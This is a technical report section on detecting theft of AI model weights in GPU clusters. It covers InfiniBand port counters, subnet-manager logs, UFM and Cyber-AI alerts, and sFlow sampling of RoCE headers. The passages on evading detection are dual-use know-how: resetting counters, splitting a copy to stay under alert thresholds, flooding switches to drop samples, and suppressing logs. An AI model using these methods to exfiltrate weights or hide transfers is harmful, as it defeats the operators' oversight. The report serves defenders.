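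Suppose machines A and B each send 2 TB while C and D each receive 2 TB. The port counters record the same four totals whether A sent to C and B to D, A sent to D and B to C, or each split its data between C and D. If A holds the model weights, B holds public training data, and D belongs to another customer, these totals cannot show whether D received stolen weights or only public data. Totals from the links between switches can sometimes rule out a pairing.

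Port counters also don't record the purpose of a transfer. If A and D were the only active machines, the operator would know that 2 TB went from one to the other, but the reading would be the same whether the data was stolen weights, a dataset, or a checkpoint that the customer had asked to move.

### Comparing counters

The ports at the two ends of a cable count the same packets, so the sending port's PortXmitData should match the receiving port's PortRcvData. A damaged packet doesn't necessarily cause a mismatch, because these totals can include packets with errors.

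The two readings usually come at slightly different times. On a full 800 Gb/s link, a one-second gap can cause a difference of 100 GB. This difference doesn't accumulate, so after a day of training the two totals should still agree to within 100 GB, and an undercount of 2 TB is easy to notice. The comparison has to use each counter's increase since the same starting time, because someone may have cleared one of the counters earlier.

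The same idea works for an entire switch, because what comes in through all its ports should go out again. This makes it possible to fill a gap. If the sent total for one port is missing, the operator can add up everything the switch received and subtract what the other ports sent. Several ordinary causes upset the balance:

- **Multicast.** A switch that receives one packet for 20 machines may send out 20 copies. If the device reports unicast and multicast packets separately, the operator can compare only the unicast packets.
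- **Drops.** A discarded packet enters the switch but doesn't leave. The error counters record how many packets this affected, not their size. At about 4,100 bytes each, a million dropped packets account for at most 4.1 GB.
- **SHARP.** When switches add up numbers for the GPUs, they consume packets and create new ones. If 32 machines each send 1 GB and only one machine on another switch needs the sum, their leaf switch receives 32 GB and sends out about 1 GB.

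With SHARP, matching receive and transmit totals can also be uninformative. In an all-reduce, the same leaf receives 32 GB from its machines and the 1 GB final result from the spine. It sends 1 GB to the spine and 32 GB to the machines. Both totals are 33 GB, even though the leaf forwarded none of the packets it received.

On an Ethernet switch, a mirror port also adds to outgoing data by sending copies of traffic. An unexplained surplus of outgoing data is worth investigating because someone may have set up a mirror to copy traffic. VXLAN has a smaller effect, since a switch that adds the outer headers sends about 50 bytes more per packet than it received, or 1.2% for full-size packets.

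### Who can falsify or clear a counter

Port counters are only as trustworthy as the machine that reports them. jingchaozhang's *Monitoring IB Counters with Prometheus and Grafana* describes an Azure cluster in which each machine has eight InfiniBand adapters. Programs on each machine, including a short Python script, read the counter files and pass them to a monitoring system. This setup is good for finding a bad cable, but a thief with administrator rights on the machine could stop the script or edit it to subtract 2 TB from the total.

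A perfquery request from a management machine avoids that script because the adapter's own agent answers it, but the adapter is still in the thief's machine. NVIDIA warns that a compromised adapter can give the subnet manager a false identity or impersonate a switch. Such an adapter might also return false counters.

The switch port at the other end of the cable is a better source than the machine's own counters. It counts incoming bytes in its own hardware, and someone who controls the machine does not necessarily control the switch. If the machine reports sending 26.4 TB but the switch received 28.4 TB from it, the operator should trust the switch's count and investigate the machine.

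Someone may still be able to clear the switch's counters remotely. `perfquery -R` resets a port's counters to zero, and a mask can limit the reset to the data and packet counters. Oracle documents a script, `ibclearcounters`, that runs on a Linux machine and clears the data and packet counters across the fabric. `ibdiagnet --pc` also clears counters across the fabric.

Suppose a thief waits until the operator has read the counters, copies 2 TB in 20 seconds and then clears them at both ends of the cable. The next reading omits the 2 TB but reveals the reset, because the total is lower than before. An 800 Gb/s port can carry at most 6 TB in a minute, so if the operator reads the counters once a minute, any counter that stood above 6 TB will read lower after a reset. Other switches on the route may still include the 2 TB in their totals, unless the thief cleared those too.

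Counters can also return to zero for innocent reasons, such as a device restart or an administrator clearing them before a test. OpenSM's performance manager clears them when they are about three-quarters full. Weiny (2013), in *opensm/perfmgr*, found that clearing the 32-bit data counters on some hardware also cleared the 64-bit ones, and changed OpenSM to stop clearing the 32-bit ones on ports that have both. OpenSM detects resets by other programs and adjusts its totals so that counting can continue. For security, the monitoring system should record when each reset happens so that someone can check it against the maintenance log.

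InfiniBand's performance management key (PM_Key) restricts who can read port counters and can also limit who may reset them. The key is an access token and does not encrypt anything, so anyone who obtains it can use it. According to NVIDIA's *IBUtils2 Utility Documentation*, ibdiagnet can read the keys from a file named guid2pmkey, so that file is worth protecting.

The PM_Key is easy to leave out of a secure configuration. NVIDIA's security guide describes it but omits it from the table of keys that NVIDIA products support. NVIDIA's practical guidelines and its *Infiniband Runbook*, which covers clusters shared by several customers, give settings for several other keys but not for this one. An operator can test the protection by trying to reset a spare switch port from an ordinary compute machine.

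Two other recommended settings offer only partial protection. One stops machines from sending subnet management packets, but counter requests are a different type of management packet and still get through. The other makes every machine a limited member of the default partition. Limited members can't send to each other there, so one machine can't clear another's counters through that partition, but a switch that is a full member may still accept the request.

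The standard SNMP traffic counters on Ethernet switches are read-only, so a machine that can query them can't reset them through SNMP. Clearing them normally requires an administrator login on the switch.

A network administrator who is stealing data can clear the counters on both InfiniBand and RoCE networks. The operator can guard against this by sending each reading to a separate system that network administrators can't change. The saved readings would still contain the totals from before the reset, except for bytes that passed between the last reading and the reset.

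## Subnet-manager logs and fabric managers

The subnet manager controls which machines may join an InfiniBand fabric, assigns their addresses and partitions, and sets the paths their packets take. It also keeps a log, while port counters measure how much data moved but not whether the machines were allowed to exchange it or what gave them permission. Operators of NVIDIA clusters often run the subnet manager as part of UFM, which also collects the port counters.

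### The subnet manager's work

NVIDIA's subnet manager is a version of OpenSM. According to NVIDIA's *SM Logs*, the subnet manager writes to `/var/log/opensm.log` when it runs alone and to a file in UFM's directory when UFM runs it.

**Discovery.** The subnet manager queries the device it is plugged into, then that device's neighbors, and so on until it has found the whole fabric. Each device returns its type (switch or adapter) and its GUID, a 64-bit identifier stored in flash memory. By default, OpenSM repeats a lighter version of this sweep every ten seconds to detect reboots and broken cables. OpenSM writes "SUBNET UP" to the log once it has configured the fabric.

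**Addresses.** The subnet manager assigns each adapter port its LID. When OpenSM finds a new port, it logs the port's GUID, its LID and the machine's name in one line. An investigator needs that line to match a saved packet header to a machine. The name is less reliable than the GUID because anyone with administrator rights on the machine can change the name.

The subnet manager calculates paths and writes a forwarding table into every switch. OpenSM can save these tables in separate files. The log mainly shows which routing method the manager used and when it had to recalculate paths, so it can't show which path a particular transfer took.

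**Partitions.** The administrator lists the members of each partition by GUID, and the subnet manager writes the matching partition keys (P_Keys) into the adapters. According to NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand*, the lower 15 bits of a P_Key are the partition's number, and the top bit is 1 for a full member and 0 for a limited member. A full member of partition 5 therefore holds 0x8005, and a limited member holds 0x0005. Two ports can communicate if their lower 15 bits match and at least one of them is a full member.

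A program can select a partition only from the table that the subnet manager wrote into its adapter. Adapters always check the partition key. Switches can also check it, which matters most when a thief controls the machines at both ends, because the thief may have tampered with both adapters.

The manual page *opensm(8) InfiniBand subnet manager and administration (SM/SA)* lists four settings for the switch's partition check: `both`, `in`, `out` and `off`. The log can show which one was in force. In a sample log from Oracle, produced by a 2012 version of OpenSM, the start-up lines include the name of the partition file and the setting `no_partition_enforcement = TRUE`. An investigator who finds this setting knows that the switches weren't checking partitions, so a lack of recorded violations at the switches isn't evidence that none occurred.

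OpenSM doesn't keep old log entries indefinitely. By default it starts a new log file every week, and the operator can also cap the file's size. A single bad cable can fill a lot of that space with entries. In NVIDIA's troubleshooting example, one port's link has gone down 154,222 times. If each failure added one line like the one in the example, the log would grow by about 24 MB.

### Traps

Between sweeps, the manager relies on traps, short messages that a switch or adapter sends to report an event. The manager acknowledges a trap with a reply that stops the device from repeating it. Both messages use a management channel that can lose packets, so the log may be missing some events.

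UFM turns traps, and some of the manager's own findings, into events. Each event has a default severity, and a separate setting determines whether it also raises an alarm. These are some of the defaults in NVIDIA's *Threshold Crossing Events Reference*:

| UFM event | Likely cause | Severity | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link is Down | Broken or unplugged cable, machine restarting | Warning | Yes |
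| Bad M_Key | Someone without the right key tried to manage a port | Minor | No |
| Bad P_Key | An adapter received a packet for a partition it isn't in | Minor | No |
| Bad P_Key Switch External Port | A switch found a packet with a forbidden P_Key | Critical | No |
| Bad Q_Key | A datagram arrived with the wrong queue key | Minor | No |
| Unallowed SM was detected | A second subnet manager that isn't on the approved list | Warning | Yes |
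| Duplicated node GUID | Two devices present the same identity | Critical | Yes |
| Topo Config Subnet Mismatch | The fabric doesn't match the operator's plan | Critical | Yes |
| GUIDs Were Added to Pkey | An administrator put a machine in a partition | Info | No |

UFM logs all of these events, but by default the four key violations, including the Critical one, raise no alarm, so someone has to read the log or change the setting. Partition violations can still raise an alarm because UFM also monitors the constraint-error counters, where a single blocked packet triggers one.

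**Ports changing state.** Trap 128 reports that a link on a switch has gone up or down. In NVIDIA's example, the log line contains the switch's LID but not the port number, so the administrator has to read the link-down counters of all 64 ports to find the bad one. A link also goes down when someone unplugs a machine, moves it or inserts an optical tap. UFM has separate security events for a new cable and for a known cable in a new location.

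The management key (M_Key) protects a port's configuration. The subnet manager gives each device its own key, and the device drops any configuration request that lacks it. The device may also send a trap reporting the attempt, but it isn't required to.

The protection the M_Key provides depends on two settings, the protection level and the lease period. At level 0, anyone can read a port's M_Key. Level 1 hides the key but still lets anyone read the port's other settings, while levels 2 and 3 reject every request without the key. The lease period matters after a request with a wrong key, which the device reports to the subnet manager. If the manager doesn't respond before the lease expires, the key stops protecting the device. This lets an operator recover from a failed manager, but it could also help an attacker who has stopped a working one from responding. A lease period of zero means the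 lease never expires.

The adapter setting that stops a machine from sending subnet management packets is a stronger defense than the M_Key, but it leaves slightly less evidence of an attempt. A blocked request never reaches another device that could report it with a Bad M_Key trap.

**Partition and queue keys.** The device that rejects a packet sends the Bad P_Key trap. The InfiniBand specification gives this trap fields for the addresses of both sender and receiver, so it is one of the few records in the fabric that identify both ends of an attempted transfer. A short log line in the format of NVIDIA's example would include only the device that sent the trap, so the operator should save the full trap. These traps often have innocent causes, such as a program that keeps running after an administrator has moved its machine to another partition.

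Q_Keys apply only to datagrams, where one queue pair accepts messages from many senders. Bulk RDMA traffic normally uses reliable connections, which have no Q_Key, so copying model weights over one can't cause a Q_Key violation. The specification also has no trap for a wrong R_Key. If a machine tries to read another machine's memory within the same partition and guesses the R_Key wrong, the adapter rejects the attempt but sends no trap to the subnet manager.

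Most fabrics have one active subnet manager and at least one on standby. When two managers detect each other, the one with the higher priority takes over, or the one with the lower GUID if their priorities are equal. Someone could therefore try to take control of the fabric by starting a high-priority manager on an ordinary machine.

Two settings guard against this. The first is the SM_Key, a secret number that all legitimate managers share. The second is a list of approved managers' GUIDs, and the active manager ignores takeover requests from any other GUID. UFM has separate events for an unapproved manager, a takeover request from one, and a manager with the wrong SM_Key. An actual failover from one manager to another raises a Critical alarm, but by default UFM doesn't write it to the event log. That default is worth changing, because otherwise the log has no entry for the failover after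 someone clears the alarm.

**Duplicate GUIDs.** Partition membership depends on GUIDs, so an attacker might give an adapter the GUID of a machine in another customer's partition. The subnet manager does not configure devices with duplicate GUIDs, which blocks the attacker's adapter but can also cut off the real machine. It cannot detect the copied GUID this way if the real machine is switched off.

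An operator can close that gap with a static topology file, which lists every cable in the fabric. Each entry records a switch's GUID and port number, the GUID, port and type of the device that should be at the other end, and whether the link should be active. The subnet manager compares the fabric with this file during its sweeps. An impostor plugged into the wrong switch port would fail the comparison even if the real machine were off. The file wouldn't help against an impostor that used the real machine's cable.

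If the manager finds a machine that isn't in the file, it notifies UFM and leaves the machine unconfigured. If a machine in the file is missing, it notifies UFM and carries on with the rest. The file needs an update for every legitimate change. For example, a replacement adapter won't work until the file is updated.

The subnet manager's companion program, the subnet administrator, answers queries about the fabric's topology and services. An intruder looking for machines to copy data from might send it many queries. The operator can limit how many requests per second each port may send, and UFM has an event for ports that exceed it.

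### What these logs never contain

The subnet manager doesn't handle ordinary traffic. Two machines in the same partition can set up an RDMA connection between themselves without the manager's approval, and the manager receives no information about when the connection opens, how long it lasts or how many bytes it carries.

Suppose machine A holds 2 TB of model weights, and machine B, which belongs to the same partition, copies all of them. Every key is correct and no link changes state, so the subnet manager's log has no new lines. The log would be the same if B had copied one kilobyte or nothing.

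The log is more useful if A and B were in different partitions, because an administrator, or someone using an administrator's account, had to add B's GUID to A's partition before the copy could start. UFM would log this as "GUIDs Were Added to Pkey", with the lowest severity and no alarm. An investigator could then look for a 2 TB rise in B's receive counter after that time. Together, the two records would be much stronger evidence than either alone, although they wouldn't prove that the 2 TB came from A.

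A Bad P_Key entry records a failed attempt. These entries can reveal an intruder who tried several machines before one responded, but the log will not include the successful attempt.

### The nearest records on RoCE

RoCE fabrics have no subnet manager. Each Ethernet switch works out its own forwarding table, usually by exchanging routes with its neighbors through BGP, the protocol that also connects the networks of the internet. The equivalent records are therefore spread over many devices:

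| Event | InfiniBand record | Nearest RoCE record |
|---|---|---|
| A machine joins | Discovery line in the subnet manager's log | Link-up message in the switch's log, and the switch's record of its neighbors |
| It gets an address | LID in the same line | DHCP server's log, or the file that assigns fixed IP addresses |
| A route changes | New sweep after a link trap | BGP messages in the logs of the affected switches |
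| A machine sends forbidden traffic | Bad P_Key trap | Access-list counter or log entry |
| Someone changes the permissions | P_Key membership event in UFM | Configuration and login logs of each switch |

RoCE packets also have a P_Key field, but Ethernet switches don't use it to separate customers. They use VLANs, separate routing tables or access lists, which are rules about which addresses may communicate. A switch normally logs packets that break a rule only if the operator has turned on logging, and it limits the number of entries to protect its processor. The rule's counter is more complete, but it doesn't identify individual senders if the rule covers many addresses.

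Collecting all these logs takes more work than reading one file from a subnet manager, but an intruder who takes over one Ethernet switch can't rewrite the other switches' records. That advantage disappears if the operator configures every switch from one central program.

None of these logs normally contains the size of a permitted RDMA transfer, so the operator again needs counters or packet samples.

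### UFM as a collector

UFM brings the subnet manager's events and the port counters of an InfiniBand fabric together. According to NVIDIA's *Telemetry*, it collects two sets of counters by default:

| Data | Interval | Maximum data per 800 Gb/s port, each direction |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 main counters, for dashboards and alarms | 30 seconds | 3 TB |
| About 120 counters, for diagnosis | 300 seconds | 30 TB |
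| Stored history, based on the main counters | 5 minutes | 30 TB |

The last column shows each interval multiplied by the port's full speed of 100 GB per second. A complete copy of the 2 TB model can start and finish between two readings, even at the shorter interval.

The copy still increases the port's total, but how noticeable the increase is depends on how much the port normally sends. In the 8,192-GPU example, averaging the gradients takes about 22 GB per port every 30 seconds, or 219 GB every five minutes. A 2 TB copy from one GPU raises the five-minute figure to about ten times its normal value, which is easy to notice. A port that is busy 30% of the time already sends 9 TB in five minutes, so the same copy adds 22%, which may be within the normal variation of some jobs.

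The stored history also shows timing in less detail than the live dashboard. The 30-second readings narrow down when the copy happened, but an investigator who arrives a week later may find only the five-minute data.

UFM has an alarm for busy ports, with a default threshold of 95% of the port's bandwidth. If UFM applies this threshold to the 30-second readings, a port has to send 2.85 TB between consecutive readings to trigger the alarm. The 2 TB copy and the example job's usual traffic total 2.02 TB, or 67% of the port's bandwidth, so even a full-speed theft wouldn't trigger it. A lower threshold would catch the theft, but on a cluster with heavier communication it would also flag ordinary training.

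The larger set of counters adds little about who communicated with whom. Most fields in NVIDIA's list describe link health, such as error rates, cable temperature and optical power. Each record also identifies the "link partner", which is the device at the other end of the cable. For a machine, this is always its leaf switch, wherever the data is going.

The detailed history takes up little enough storage to keep. NVIDIA measured 100 MB per hour for a fabric of 1,000 nodes with eight ports each when UFM stored a reading every 30 seconds. That is about 100 bytes per reading for each port, or 72 GB in total over 30 days. At the default interval of five minutes, the history needs a tenth of that storage.

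The example cluster has 1,024 machines with eight ports each, slightly more than the largest fabric in NVIDIA's measurements. A two-tier network adds about three switch ports for every adapter port. If UFM stores data for those ports at the same rate, a month of history sampled every 30 seconds takes up nearly 300 GB, which fits on one ordinary drive. A day of packet headers from the same cluster would need about two million times as much space. NVIDIA cautions that shorter sampling intervals can affect performance and suggests asking its support staff before changing the interval on a production system.

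### UFM Cyber-AI

NVIDIA sells an addition to UFM called Cyber-AI, which looks for unusual patterns in this data. In an announcement on its developer forum, NVIDIA claims that the product uses AI "to detect security threats and operational issues". NVIDIA also claims in the accompanying blog post that Cyber-AI learns how a data center normally operates and detects "abnormal use" from traffic patterns, temperature and other measurements. The manuals give a better idea of what it can detect than these vendor claims do.

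NVIDIA's *Cyber-AI Analytics*, the manual chapter for version 2.10.3 from March 2025, describes three kinds of alert that might apply to a theft.

For **network alerts**, Cyber-AI averages the counters across the whole cluster once an hour and compares the result with the previous month. By default, a difference of more than 20% triggers an alert. The example cluster sends about 21,600 TB per hour to average its gradients, so a thief would have to copy the weights more than 2,000 times in an hour to trigger one. Starting or stopping a large training job would easily trigger one too.

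**Tenant alerts** cover one partition at a time. Cyber-AI combines each P_Key's member list with the members' counters, so the operator can see each customer's traffic separately. That would be a good basis for detecting theft, but the alert responds to congestion, with a default threshold of 70%. It therefore misses stolen data copied over an uncongested path and may trigger many times for a badly balanced training job. The graphs behind the alert are more useful, because an operator can check whether a partition was active when its customer had no job running.

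**Link anomaly alerts** are the most promising of the three because they cover individual ports. Cyber-AI calculates how far a port's measurements are from their usual values, for example in standard deviations, and assigns the anomaly a severity. NVIDIA's manual for version 2.14.1 lists the inputs, which are mostly error counters and measurements of signal quality but also include the bytes and packets that the port sent and received.

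The same manual includes an example alert for a port whose waiting time was 130% above average. In the 8,192-GPU example, a port sends 2.6 TB per hour, and a thief who copies the weights from one GPU within an hour increases that by 76%, which might be enough for an alert. Spreading the copy over ten hours reduces the hourly increase to 7.6%. Copying a slice from each of 512 GPUs within one hour reduces it to 0.15% on each sending port, too little to stand out.

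The dashboard's baselines are also a poor fit for training clusters. It compares a port with its average over the previous week, or with the same hour on the same weekday over the past month, which suits a network whose traffic follows the working week. A training run may continue day and night for weeks and then give way to a job with a completely different pattern, and every port would then look anomalous.

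It is also unclear how much of this remains in the product. For version 2.13.0, NVIDIA's *Cyber-AI Analytics* no longer lists network or tenant alerts, and the release notes, NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features in This Release*, mention only support for a separate M_Key per port. The 2.14.1 manual still lists the input counters for both kinds of alert among its events, but its analytics chapter omits them. For version 2.16.1, NVIDIA's *Cyber-AI Analytics* describes link anomalies, predictions of link failures and a status overview. NVIDIA may have removed the other alerts or just stopped documenting them. It still describes the newest version, 2.18.1, as identifying "abnormal usage patterns" (NVIDIA). Operators who rely on these alerts should check that their installed version has them.

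There is little evidence that Cyber-AI detects intruders. NVIDIA's blog post doesn't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, or describe a test in which someone tried to steal data. The software can improve its link failure predictions by comparing actual failures with the measurements from the 1 to 24 hours before. Thefts of model weights are too rare, and too rarely discovered, to provide similar training data.

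Two features relate more directly to security. One is an optional add-on based on Morpheus, NVIDIA's framework for security software. It uses GPU measurements to recognize cryptocurrency mining, which keeps a GPU busy with an unusual kind of work. The add-on is unlikely to detect a theft of weights, because copying data out of GPU memory takes hardly any computation.

The other feature is cable analysis. The 2.10.3 manual lists "intrusion" among the things the analysis can detect, and its inputs include the optical power that each end of a cable receives. An optical tap that takes half the light lowers the received power by three decibels. That drop, right after a short link failure, would be a reason to physically inspect the cable, though a dirty connector or an aging laser can also reduce the power.

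### If the intruder controls the manager

Everything so far assumes that the subnet manager and UFM can be trusted. Someone who controls them can add a machine to a partition, copy the data and remove the machine again. They could also change routes, approve a second subnet manager or edit the static topology file so that an extra machine looks legitimate.

The intruder could also reduce the evidence. A 2014 OpenFabrics Alliance presentation describes a setting that gives each part of OpenSM its own logging level, so the intruder could turn down messages about partitions and leave the rest unchanged. OpenSM also has an option to erase its log when it starts. In UFM, an administrator can change which events raise alarms, suppress events and turn off port-counter history.

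Some of these actions leave traces, because UFM generates an event when someone suppresses events, disables the history or purges its database, and whenever a user connects. The event for disabling the history has the lowest severity and raises no alarm by default, so an operator should change those settings. An intruder who can edit files on the server directly might avoid triggering these events or delete them afterwards.

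A standby UFM server doesn't protect against this. According to the 2.14.1 manual, the standby copies the main server's file system as it changes, so it copies deletions too.

Log entries, like counter readings, need to be copied to a separate machine outside the network administrators' control as soon as they appear. An intruder can then falsify new entries but not the ones already copied. The intruder's login and first change to a partition may reach the separate machine before the intruder can stop the forwarding. If the log normally gets an entry every few minutes, a long gap is also a reason to investigate. The subnet manager can send regular test messages to make gaps easier to notice.

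A compromised manager can send false entries from the beginning, so storing the log separately doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. The operator can compare the entries with records from another source. InfiniBand switches keep their own event logs and can be set to send them to a remote server, as the changes listed in NVIDIA's *Document Revision History* (2025) show. The switches also have a management connection outside the InfiniBand fabric, so their logs don't have to pass through UFM.

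Suppose the separate log server has no record of a partition change, but a copy of B's partition table, read directly from the adapter or its switch, includes a partition that B shouldn't be in. Someone must have changed the table without leaving the normal record. The operator could then check the saved counters for a large transfer to B, and the UFM server's login records for whoever made the change. If the intruder has already restored the original table, a new copy won't show the change, so the operator has to read the tables regularly and keep the copies.

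## Sampling packet headers on RoCE networks

Packet headers identify both ends of a successful transfer, which port counters and subnet-manager logs normally don't. Ethernet switches can copy the headers of a small random share of packets to a server, usually with the sFlow standard. This works for RoCE because every RoCE packet begins with ordinary Ethernet and IP headers.

### One sample from start to end

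Suppose machine A copies the 2 TB of model weights to machine B over RoCE. The copy takes 488 million full-size packets, which all enter the leaf switch through A's port. The switch samples an average of 1 in 800,000 packets there.

1. **Selection.** Phaal and Lavine (2004), in *sFlow Version 5*, describe a countdown that falls by one with each packet. At zero, the switch takes a sample and restarts the countdown from a random number. These numbers average 800,000, and every packet has the same chance of selection. A fixed interval would be risky in a training cluster, because it could keep landing on the same part of a repeating traffic pattern.
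2. **Truncation.** The switch copies the start of the packet, by default 128 bytes. It adds the packet's original length and the ports where the packet came in and will go out. It knows the output port because it takes the sample after making its forwarding decision.
3. **Export.** Within a second, the switch sends the sample to a server called a collector, in a UDP datagram that normally goes to port 6343. UDP doesn't resend lost datagrams.
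4. **Decoding.** The collector reads the IP addresses of A and B, recognizes RoCE by UDP port 4791, and then reads the Base Transport Header (BTH), including the destination queue pair and operation code.
5. **Scaling.** The sample represents 800,000 packets of about 4,158 bytes each, or 3.3 GB. The whole copy produces about 610 samples, which add up to 2.03 TB including headers. The number of samples varies by chance, so this is an estimate.

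The collector needs the original packet length for the last step, and SolarWinds lists it among the fields of a sample. Each sample also includes a running total of the packets the switch could have sampled, which lets the collector correct for lost samples. If the total rises by 488 million and only 500 samples arrive, each sample represents 976,000 packets instead of 800,000.

Samples also have a field for the number of samples the switch discarded, but a zero there doesn't always mean that none were discarded. ALAXALA's switch always reports zero, according to the company's *Configuration Guide Vol. 2*.

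### What the headers reveal

| Question | Port counters | Header samples |
|---|---|---|
| How much data passed through the port? | Exact total | Estimate |
| Which machine sent it? | Only at the sender's own port | Source IP address |
| Which machine received it? | Only at the receiver's own port | Destination IP address |
| Which connection did it use? | No | Destination queue pair |
| Was it a read or a write? | Only if the device counts operation codes | Operation code |

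Sampled packet headers can show where each sender's data went when A and B each send 2 TB and C and D each receive 2 TB. If about 610 samples are from A to D and none are from A to C, then A's data went to D.

The operation code shows which side started the transfer. Read responses have their own codes, which *packet.transport.ib*, a Linux decoding module, distinguishes from plain acknowledgements. If the samples are read responses from A to B, a program on B requested the data, and an investigator should look there first.

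According to slides from Netdev, a Linux networking conference, only the first packet of each message in an RDMA write has an additional header after the BTH, containing the memory address, the R_Key and the length of the whole message. If A writes one megabyte at a time, one packet in 256 has this header, so two or three of the 610 samples would include it.

The sequence number can improve the estimate of a transfer's size. It rises by one with each data packet on a connection and repeats after 16.8 million packets, or 69 GB. The difference between the sequence numbers in two samples from the same queue pair therefore gives the number of packets sent between those samples. At a sampling rate of 1 in 800,000, the number will almost never complete a full cycle between two samples. Adding up these differences should measure a long copy over one connection more accurately than multiplying the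 number of samples by 800,000. This works less well if the thief splits the copy across many connections, because each then has few samples.

A sample may contain part of the stolen data. A typical RoCE packet has 54 bytes of headers, so a 128-byte sample includes 74 bytes of payload, enough for 37 model parameters at two bytes each. An investigator could search a checkpoint for the same 37 values in the same order. A match would be strong evidence that the packet contained weights, though not that the transfer was illicit. A thief can prevent a match by encrypting the weights or converting them to another precision before sending them.

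These details also make the samples sensitive. Ordinary sFlow datagrams are unencrypted, so anyone who can read them on the management network can learn the cluster's traffic patterns and obtain some R_Keys and fragments of customer data. An attacker who can alter the datagrams can also remove samples that show a theft.

On storage networks that use VXLAN, the BTH ends at about byte 104 and fits in the default sample. If both the inner and outer packets use IPv6, the BTH begins after byte 132 and the default sample leaves it out, so the operator needs a switch with a longer limit. Nokia, for example, specifies a maximum of 512 bytes for outgoing samples on its 7250 IXR Gen 3 routers.

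### Is RoCE invisible to sFlow?

RDMA bypasses the host's operating system, which hides RoCE traffic from tcpdump on the host. An sFlow switch can still monitor this traffic because it copies packets as they pass through its own hardware.

The collector may still fail to decode what follows the UDP header. In the discussion thread *Soft-RoCE*, Gour (2018) asked how to view RoCE traffic in the collector sFlow-RT. Peter Phaal, who co-wrote the sFlow specification, replied that sFlow-RT had no RoCE decoder yet but could already filter on UDP port 4791 and add up the bytes between each pair of IP addresses. The next day he announced a version that decoded the BTH and labeled RDMA reads and writes. sFlow-RT now has an add-on, *AI Metrics*, specifically for RoCE traffic in training clusters.

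If a collector shows RoCE traffic only as "UDP", the operator needs a better decoder but can keep the same switches. If the collector saved the raw headers, the new decoder can also read old samples.

### Settings on real switches

Cumulus Linux is NVIDIA's operating system for Ethernet switches. The table compares its sFlow settings, documented in NVIDIA's *Monitoring System Statistics and Network Traffic with sFlow*, with those in Arista's *sFlow*.

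| Setting | Cumulus Linux | Arista |
|---|---|---|
| Default at 400 Gb/s | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| Default at 800 Gb/s | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| Samples from a 2 TB copy at 800 Gb/s | About 610 | About 466 |
| Limit | 16,384 samples per second per switch | 1 in 16,384 packets, unless the administrator overrides it |
| Direction | Incoming packets only | Incoming by default, outgoing on some models |
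| Initial state | Off | Off |

Both columns list 16,384, but NVIDIA's figure limits how many samples a switch sends per second, while Arista's limits the share of packets a switch samples.

The most important detail for security is that sampling is off by default in Cumulus Linux, so an operator who turns it on after an incident has no samples of the incident. The sFlow service doesn't start at boot until an administrator enables it, and NVIDIA also describes sFlow as off by default on individual ports.

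The Cumulus defaults produce far fewer samples than the cap allows. A fully loaded 800 Gb/s port carries about 24 million full-size packets per second, which produces 30 samples per second. A switch with 64 such ports sends 1,920 samples per second. The operator could change the ratio to 1 in 100,000 and stay under the cap, at 15,360 samples per second. The 2 TB copy would then produce nearly 4,900 samples.

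Small packets reach the cap much faster. A port can carry up to 1.19 billion minimum-size packets per second, so twelve ports full of them would exceed the cap of 16,384 samples per second even at the default ratio. A thief who controls a dozen machines could try to flood the switch this way so that it discards samples of the theft. The flood would be obvious in the packet counters, and the thief's adapters may not be able to send that many packets.

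Phaal and Lavine's specification allows a switch to double N each time it produces too many samples, for example changing the sampling ratio from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000. The switch must not return to the old value automatically, so an operator should monitor the ratio reported in the samples and restore it after a flood.

On Arista switches, an administrator can sample more often than the normal limit of 1 packet in 16,384 by adding the keyword `dangerous` to the command. Even at that limit, 64 fully loaded ports would produce about 94,000 samples per second, and Arista warns that a switch may drop samples it can't process. Some models have accelerator chips that process the samples without the switch's main processor, but Arista lists such models only in the 7280, 7500 and 7800 series.

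Sampling only incoming packets still covers everything the machines send if sFlow is on at every leaf port that faces a machine. Arista switches don't normally sample packets that an access rule blocks, so failed attempts to reach another customer may be missing. Some models have a command to include blocked packets.

### Flow records and IPFIX

IPFIX is a standard for exporting flow records, which summarize packets that share properties such as addresses and port numbers. A switch can create these records from sampled packets. According to Hornsberger and Kamisetty, the hardware on Arista switches samples packets at the configured ratio, and a program on the switch's processor combines the samples into records for an IPFIX collector.

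For the 2 TB copy, an sFlow collector would receive about 610 headers. An IPFIX collector might receive only a few records with the addresses, UDP ports, start and end times, and number of sampled packets. The IPFIX records take less storage, but they contain only the fields the switch exports. If the queue pair isn't one of them, nobody can recover it later.

Standard IPFIX has no fields for the Base Transport Header. *Export of RoCEv2 Base Transport Header (BTH) Information* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes fields for the operation code, partition key, destination queue pair, sequence number and several flags. It also proposes a field for the source queue pair "if present", which would usually be empty for bulk data.

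Lin and Zhang, who work for the Chinese network equipment maker H3C, submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) on February 27, 2026. It is an individual draft that no IETF working group has adopted. Such drafts last at most six months, and this one was set to expire on August 31. Its history page lists only the February version, so the draft has expired unless they have since posted a revision. The proposed fields also have no official numbers yet, so a collector can't count on different vendors using the same ones.

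Arista already has its own version. In a notice from April 2026, updated in July, Hornsberger (2026) describes "RoCEv2 aware sampled flow tracking" with IPFIX export for AI traffic. The notice doesn't list the exported fields, so an operator should check that the records include the destination queue pair and operation code before relying on the feature in an investigation.

Juniper's *DC Flow Analyzer* describes a feature of some QFX switches that counts the packets in each flow without sampling. It identifies a flow by its addresses, ports and destination queue pair, and misses only the packets that arrive before the switch has set up the counter. For a 2 TB copy, this count should be much more precise than an estimate from 610 samples.

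The switch can track at most 8,000 flows, so a thief might fill the table with small flows before starting the copy. By default, the switch also deletes a flow's record 60 to 65 seconds after its last packet. The records are available only through a command on the switch, so unless a script runs that command about once a minute and saves the output, the record of a 20-second copy will be gone before anyone looks for it.

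### The gap on InfiniBand

sFlow could in principle cover InfiniBand too. Besides counters, Almog and Phaal defined structures for sampled InfiniBand packets in their 2013 draft. These include the source and destination LIDs, the longer GIDs if present, and the partition key, destination queue pair and operation code. A collector would get almost the same information as on RoCE, although it would need the subnet manager's records to match LIDs to machines.

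Sampling requires both a data format and a switch that can select packets at random and copy their headers. Almog worked for Mellanox, the InfiniBand manufacturer that NVIDIA later acquired, but it is unclear whether any InfiniBand switch on the market exports such samples, so a buyer who needs them should ask for a demonstration.

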